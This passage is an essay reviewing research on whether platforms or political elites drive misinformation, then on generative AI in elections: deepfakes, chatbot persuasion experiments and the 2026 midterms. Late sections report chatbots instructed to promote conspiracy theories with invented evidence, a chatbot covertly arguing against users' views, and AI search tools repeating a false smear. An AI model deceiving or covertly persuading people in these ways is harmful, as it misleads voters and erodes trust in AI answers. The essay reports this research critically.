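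Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, party loyalty and hostility between the parties, and found that only the opinions changed. They did not test whether people believed specific false claims. One question came close by asking whether the investigations were an attempt to stop Trump's campaign, but the answers are hard to classify as simply true or false.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that reordering people's feeds changed their hostility towards the other party. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts on X expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved these posts up or down the feed. The experiment lasted ten days, with feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. Those who saw fewer such posts felt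 about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0 to 100 scale, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers also measured anger and sadness, but not factual beliefs.

The evidence on factual beliefs is more favourable to Nyhan. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study was not an experiment, and its results for the average user could miss harm to the heaviest users. In another part of the Meta project, researchers paid some people to leave Facebook for the six weeks before the election. Leaving had no significant effect on an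 overall measure of knowledge, but secondary analyses suggested it may have reduced belief in misinformation circulating online.

### The case for greater harm

Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued in Nature in June 2024 that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than sceptical researchers allow. They pointed to the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. Nyhan agrees that this claim is dangerous. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said misinformation had powered an attack on democracy and helped enable the politicians who tried to overturn the result. Since a sitting president led the campaign to overturn it, the example supports the importance of elites at least as much as that of platforms.

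The critics have a stronger case on vaccines. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested in experiments how much different headlines reduced people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then combined the results with data on how many Facebook users saw such material. They found that misleading headlines from mainstream outlets did much more harm than outright false stories. Material that fact-checkers hadn't flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the material they had. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), an exploratory analysis suggested that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen vaccine-sceptical content.

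That last figure is an estimate built from survey answers and views, not a count of people who refused a vaccine. But the work shows a gap in the figures on exposure. A headline about a doctor who died after being vaccinated can be accurate and still leave readers with a false belief about the risk, and a tally of untrustworthy websites would miss it. This finding does not necessarily conflict with the 2024 paper, which Watts co-wrote with Nyhan, because false websites can be rare while misleading news, which starts with journalists, is common.

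Nyhan's 2020 paper also cited evidence of harm online, including the estimate that rumours in 2008 increased belief that Obama was a Muslim. It also cited a study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, which found that false stories spread faster and further than true ones on Twitter. But that study measured sharing, which is a poor guide to what people see. Budak and colleagues report that fake news sites received 7 percent of clicks on links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 percent in representative data.

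### Can elites and platforms be separated?

Nyhan's comparison of elites and platforms requires separating their effects, but politicians now make many of their claims on platforms, as Palin did with her "death panel" post. Petrova (2026) reports in *Republican-aligned actors issued nearly three-quarters of fact-checked 2024 election hoaxes* that both politicians and anonymous users spread hoaxes during the 2024 presidential election. When a politician's false post reaches millions of people, the platform has helped determine who sees the politician's claim.

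In the X experiment, for example, the algorithm seems to have changed opinions partly by introducing people to political activists, some of whom are elites in Nyhan's sense. Fewer people would have followed these activists without the algorithm, but it also needed their posts to promote, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the effect is due to each.

Platforms may also influence what elites decide to say. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that because ranking rewards some messages, the people who post them learn what will spread. A senator might learn that wild accusations get more attention than careful criticism, and start making more of them. If television reports the accusations, people hear them whichever feed they have. An experiment that compares users with different feeds would then find no difference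 between the groups, even if the algorithm had made both worse informed.

Clementson's article is a commentary, and its argument needs evidence on how politicians' behaviour changes when the rewards change. But Clementson identifies a possible effect that none of the feed experiments could have detected. Budak and colleagues allow for a version of it when they say that social media could in theory push news producers towards more sensational or partisan content. Nyhan made a related point in the podcast, saying that the small minority who consume a lot of harmful content may influence how elites behave.

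The experiments suggest that changing an established user's feed for a few months does little to their factual beliefs, which is a narrower conclusion than "elites matter more than platforms". They can't show how much influence politicians would have if platforms didn't give them a cheap way to reach supporters. Nyhan has a stronger argument when he points out that American polarisation began decades before social media, because that counts against treating platforms as its original cause.

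In the podcast, Nyhan said that "deplatforming clearly works" and that companies were right to remove Trump after the January 6 attack. He was talking about Trump's reach, which is easier to reduce than false belief. Removing a whole platform has been less successful. When Parler, a social network popular with the far right, went offline after the attack, its users turned to similar sites, and Budak and colleagues report no discernible fall in the overall consumption of fringe content. A politician who is removed may lose a large casual audience, but committed users can find what they want elsewhere.

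Nyhan nevertheless regards deplatforming as a last resort. He called giant companies' ability to decide who can reach the public a "tremendously dangerous power", and mentioned mistakes platforms had made over masks during the pandemic and over stories about Hunter Biden's laptop. His position is consistent, but it complicates his argument, because if companies have that much power over a president's audience, they are an important part of how elites spread false claims.

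### What the 2024 authors ask of platforms

Budak and colleagues want platforms to report how much false and extreme content their heaviest consumers see, as well as the average. In the podcast, Nyhan endorsed a suggestion by a former head of Facebook's civic team that the company should manage for the 99th percentile of exposure. Budak and colleagues also want to hold platforms accountable for features other than algorithms that help producers of harmful content find an audience and make money from it, such as subscriptions, payments to creators and tools for adding people to groups. They also ask platforms to work out how to stop false claims by politicians and the mainstream press from spreading so effectively.

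Second, they want platforms to be more transparent by giving outside researchers access to data, with protections for privacy, and running more experiments with academics. Bagchi and colleagues argue that companies should also disclose major changes to their algorithms, since researchers who register their plans in advance can still be misled by a change they don't know about. Access matters more now because the old results are going out of date. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure to falsehoods there "could increase considerably". The intervention they tested relied on fact-checkers' verdicts, so Meta could no longer carry it out in the United States.

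The authors also call for much more research outside the United States and Western Europe, because some countries have weak or censored news media and platforms have put less effort into moderation there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13 percent of that time went on material from outside the United States. As of 2021, the company offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70.

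## What the argument implies about generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people also use it to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people. Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected generative AI to mislead voters on a huge scale. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni predicted "a tsunami of misinformation" in Fortune (2023), but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

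Nyhan's argument points towards a calmer forecast about generative AI, but other researchers made that forecast. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay quote the 2024 paper by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues on the demand for false content online, then add their own conclusion about AI. The quoted passage doesn't mention AI, so their conclusion shouldn't be attributed to Nyhan.

A false claim misleads a person only if someone makes it and the person sees and believes it. Generative AI makes false claims easier to produce, but they were already easy to produce. The "death panel" claim took a single Facebook post. If false beliefs depend mainly on what people want to believe and on what their leaders repeat, a large volume of AI-generated fakes should change few minds. AI should matter most when someone with a large, loyal audience uses it. Chatbots should also have little success in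 talking people out of views that suit their party.

### What happened in 2024

Simon and Altay had already taken a sceptical position in a 2023 article with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. In their later review, they respond to the fear that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation by arguing that people's attention is limited. Campaigns already bombard voters with messages, and most people get their political news from a few sources they trust. Anyone who wants false stories can already find plenty. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available.

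Simon and Altay expect better fakes to make little difference because crude ones already work. Someone who wants a politician to seem drunk can slow down a real video. They think a video's source matters more than its quality, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC would have far more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user. They concede that AI probably helps people who make misinformation more than it helps news organisations, which have reputations to lose.

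Another fear is that AI will let campaigns tailor a message to every voter. Simon and Altay cite experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which personalised messages from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, persuaded people no more than its generic ones. Even if tailoring worked, a campaign would still have to pay to get each message to the right person.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, judged that nobody had meant to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some were parodies, and in another, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to make something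 similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

The News Literacy Project found that "cheap fakes" made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the US election. One of the most famous AI cases fits Nyhan's argument especially well. Donald Trump shared images, some of them AI-generated, suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Anyone with photo-editing software could have made similar images, but few could have shown them to as many people as Trump did.

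WIRED could list only the cases somebody had noticed, so its database would miss a fake that circulated privately or that nobody recognised. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. A count of cases doesn't show how many people saw each fake or believed it. One video is cheap to make without AI at a few hundred dollars, but a thousand at $300 each would cost $300,000. Kapoor and Narayanan show that nobody needed AI to make these fakes. They rely on the argument about demand, rather than on the 78 cases, to conclude that mass production wouldn't matter much either.

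Simon and Altay conclude that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI in 2024. Their conclusion resembles Nyhan's, but they attribute less power to elites than he does. They argue that people stop following their party when it goes too far against their interests, and that following it is often a sensible shortcut. Their forecast rests mainly on how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people of anything. Nyhan's account leaves more room for AI to do harm, because a party leader who uses it already has an audience that is ready to believe. A leader can also benefit by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-generated, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a real danger.

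### Chatbots that argue with one person

Most of this evidence concerns content that people see in a feed or an advertisement. A chatbot can respond to a person's own doubts for as long as they keep typing, which could make it much more persuasive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Each person then discussed their theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

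When the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by about 4.5 points, roughly a third of the earlier increase, but lowered belief about as much as before. In some conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. The instruction didn't remove the danger entirely, because a chatbot can also mislead people with true statements that leave out context.

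Some of this is easy to reconcile with Nyhan's argument. The participants began undecided, so few had a strong reason to defend either answer. When a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims, belief fell below its starting point. After a chatbot had argued for a theory, people also became only slightly more willing, if at all, to share posts promoting it.

Undecided people are an important part of the problem. Graham and Yair found that about half of those who endorsed the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election were guessing. If they are as easy to persuade as Costello's participants, a chatbot could make many of them confident in the claim or talk them out of it. Costello and colleagues also found no reliable link between people's political identification and how much the chatbot changed their beliefs. That result fits poorly with an explanation based on group identity,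 although the participants chose their own theories and some of these, such as a cover-up at Area 51, have little to do with party.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions on British policy 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and contained far more factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

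These were opinions about policy, which can change without anyone coming to believe something false. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. A single conversation also lacks the repetition that Nyhan thinks sustains false beliefs.

Party loyalty seems to protect people from persuasion by chatbots less than Nyhan's account would suggest. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that experiments in four countries moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. Like the Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN, these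 people took in information that didn't suit their side. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations about issues such as housing and immigration made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, while attempts to make them more confident failed. If that holds more widely, chatbots may be better at weakening partisans' views than at strengthening them.

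People may not bother to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

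If partisans engage in less motivated reasoning with a chatbot, and so argue with it less than they would with a person, it could correct or mislead them more easily than a person could. But they may well argue harder about an election than about when to exercise, since few people's identity depends on the latter.

People may regain some resistance to a chatbot's persuasion when they know its purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), labeling the chatbot as AI made little difference to its influence on British policy issues, but telling people about its instructions to persuade them reduced that influence. A similar warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts* (2026), where chatbots used evidence to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Warnings may work better against advocacy than against good evidence, but this is only a guess because the two studies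 covered such different topics.

Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that interactive or customised AI messages persuaded people little more than a single generic message. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a much larger British study of more than 42,000 people, in which conversations were 41 to 52 percent more effective than static messages, depending on the model. In that study, including many facts made the AI more persuasive, while personalising its answers did little.

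### Getting people to listen

In most of these experiments, researchers recruited people to talk with a chatbot about a topic that interested the researchers. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's opinions when it has to wait for the subject to come up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

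Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Their experiment is probably the best evidence for the sceptics' forecast, because it shows how much less persuasive chatbots can be outside a survey. But the effect may have been small because the policy seldom came up, rather than because people resisted what the chatbot told them. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot about election fraud would hear much more about it. The experiment also measured an opinion about one policy, so it doesn't show whether eight weeks of false claims would produce false beliefs.

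Reaching people also costs money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both whether voters would receive a message and whether they would accept it. Simon reports their estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. However, the researchers also judged that traditional methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

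Models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. So Simon and Altay's earlier view that AI was not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages looks dated, although their point about attention doesn't depend on that view.

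### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the spending. If AI matters most when elites use it, this is the kind of use to watch, because party organisations have the money to show advertisements to people who already trust the party.

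The spending doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. Campaigns often pay for advertisements that have very little effect, and an AI-generated advertisement needn't be false. In Kapoor and Narayanan's sample from 2024, 19 of the 22 uses of AI by candidates or their supporters were apparently meant to improve campaign material rather than to mislead. Even when an advertisement is false, many people who agree with it may have already believed the claim.

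Tadepalli argues that the advertisements failed. Republicans lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If AI had caused a late swing towards the party that used it most, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. But they might have done worse without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many other reasons. How people vote is also a poor measure of what they believe about the facts.

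Results from AI text messaging are more informative. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7 percent of them replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 percent kept talking for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. A few hundred votes could decide a very close race, but this is far from the mass persuasion we might expect from the experiments.

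Foreign propagandists have also had trouble finding an audience. In its first report on influence operations that used its tools, OpenAI described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Still, a false claim can do damage without persuading many people. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, which works with American election officials, says these officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. He thinks AI's support for false conspiracy theories is part of the reason. That kind of harm would not show up in the election results or the polls. To find out whether the advertisements misled voters, researchers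 would have to randomly assign who sees them and then ask people about the specific claims.

### When people ask the chatbot

Attention is much less of an obstacle when people ask a chatbot for the facts. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it, as Jessica Brandt describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

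The episode exposes a weakness in the sceptics' case. Simon and Altay expect people to ignore unfamiliar sources, but a voter who would ignore an anonymous account might believe the same claim in an answer from Google. We don't know how many voters saw those answers or believed them. We can't learn much about this risk from the 2024 elections either, because few people were then using AI for news. Even in 2025, only 7 percent of people in the international survey that Simon and Altay cite used it for news. Hackenburg and colleagues now estimate that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

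AI companies don't fit neatly into Nyhan's division between elites and platforms. A company that decides how its chatbot answers political questions does more than distribute what other people post, but it isn't a politician, a pundit or a partisan news outlet. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

Costello's last experiment suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. The models were told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

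If the public comes to see a chatbot as belonging to one party, its answers could start to work like cues from political elites. A chatbot that both sides trusted could reach people who hold a false belief while they are asking about it, which fact-checkers rarely manage to do.
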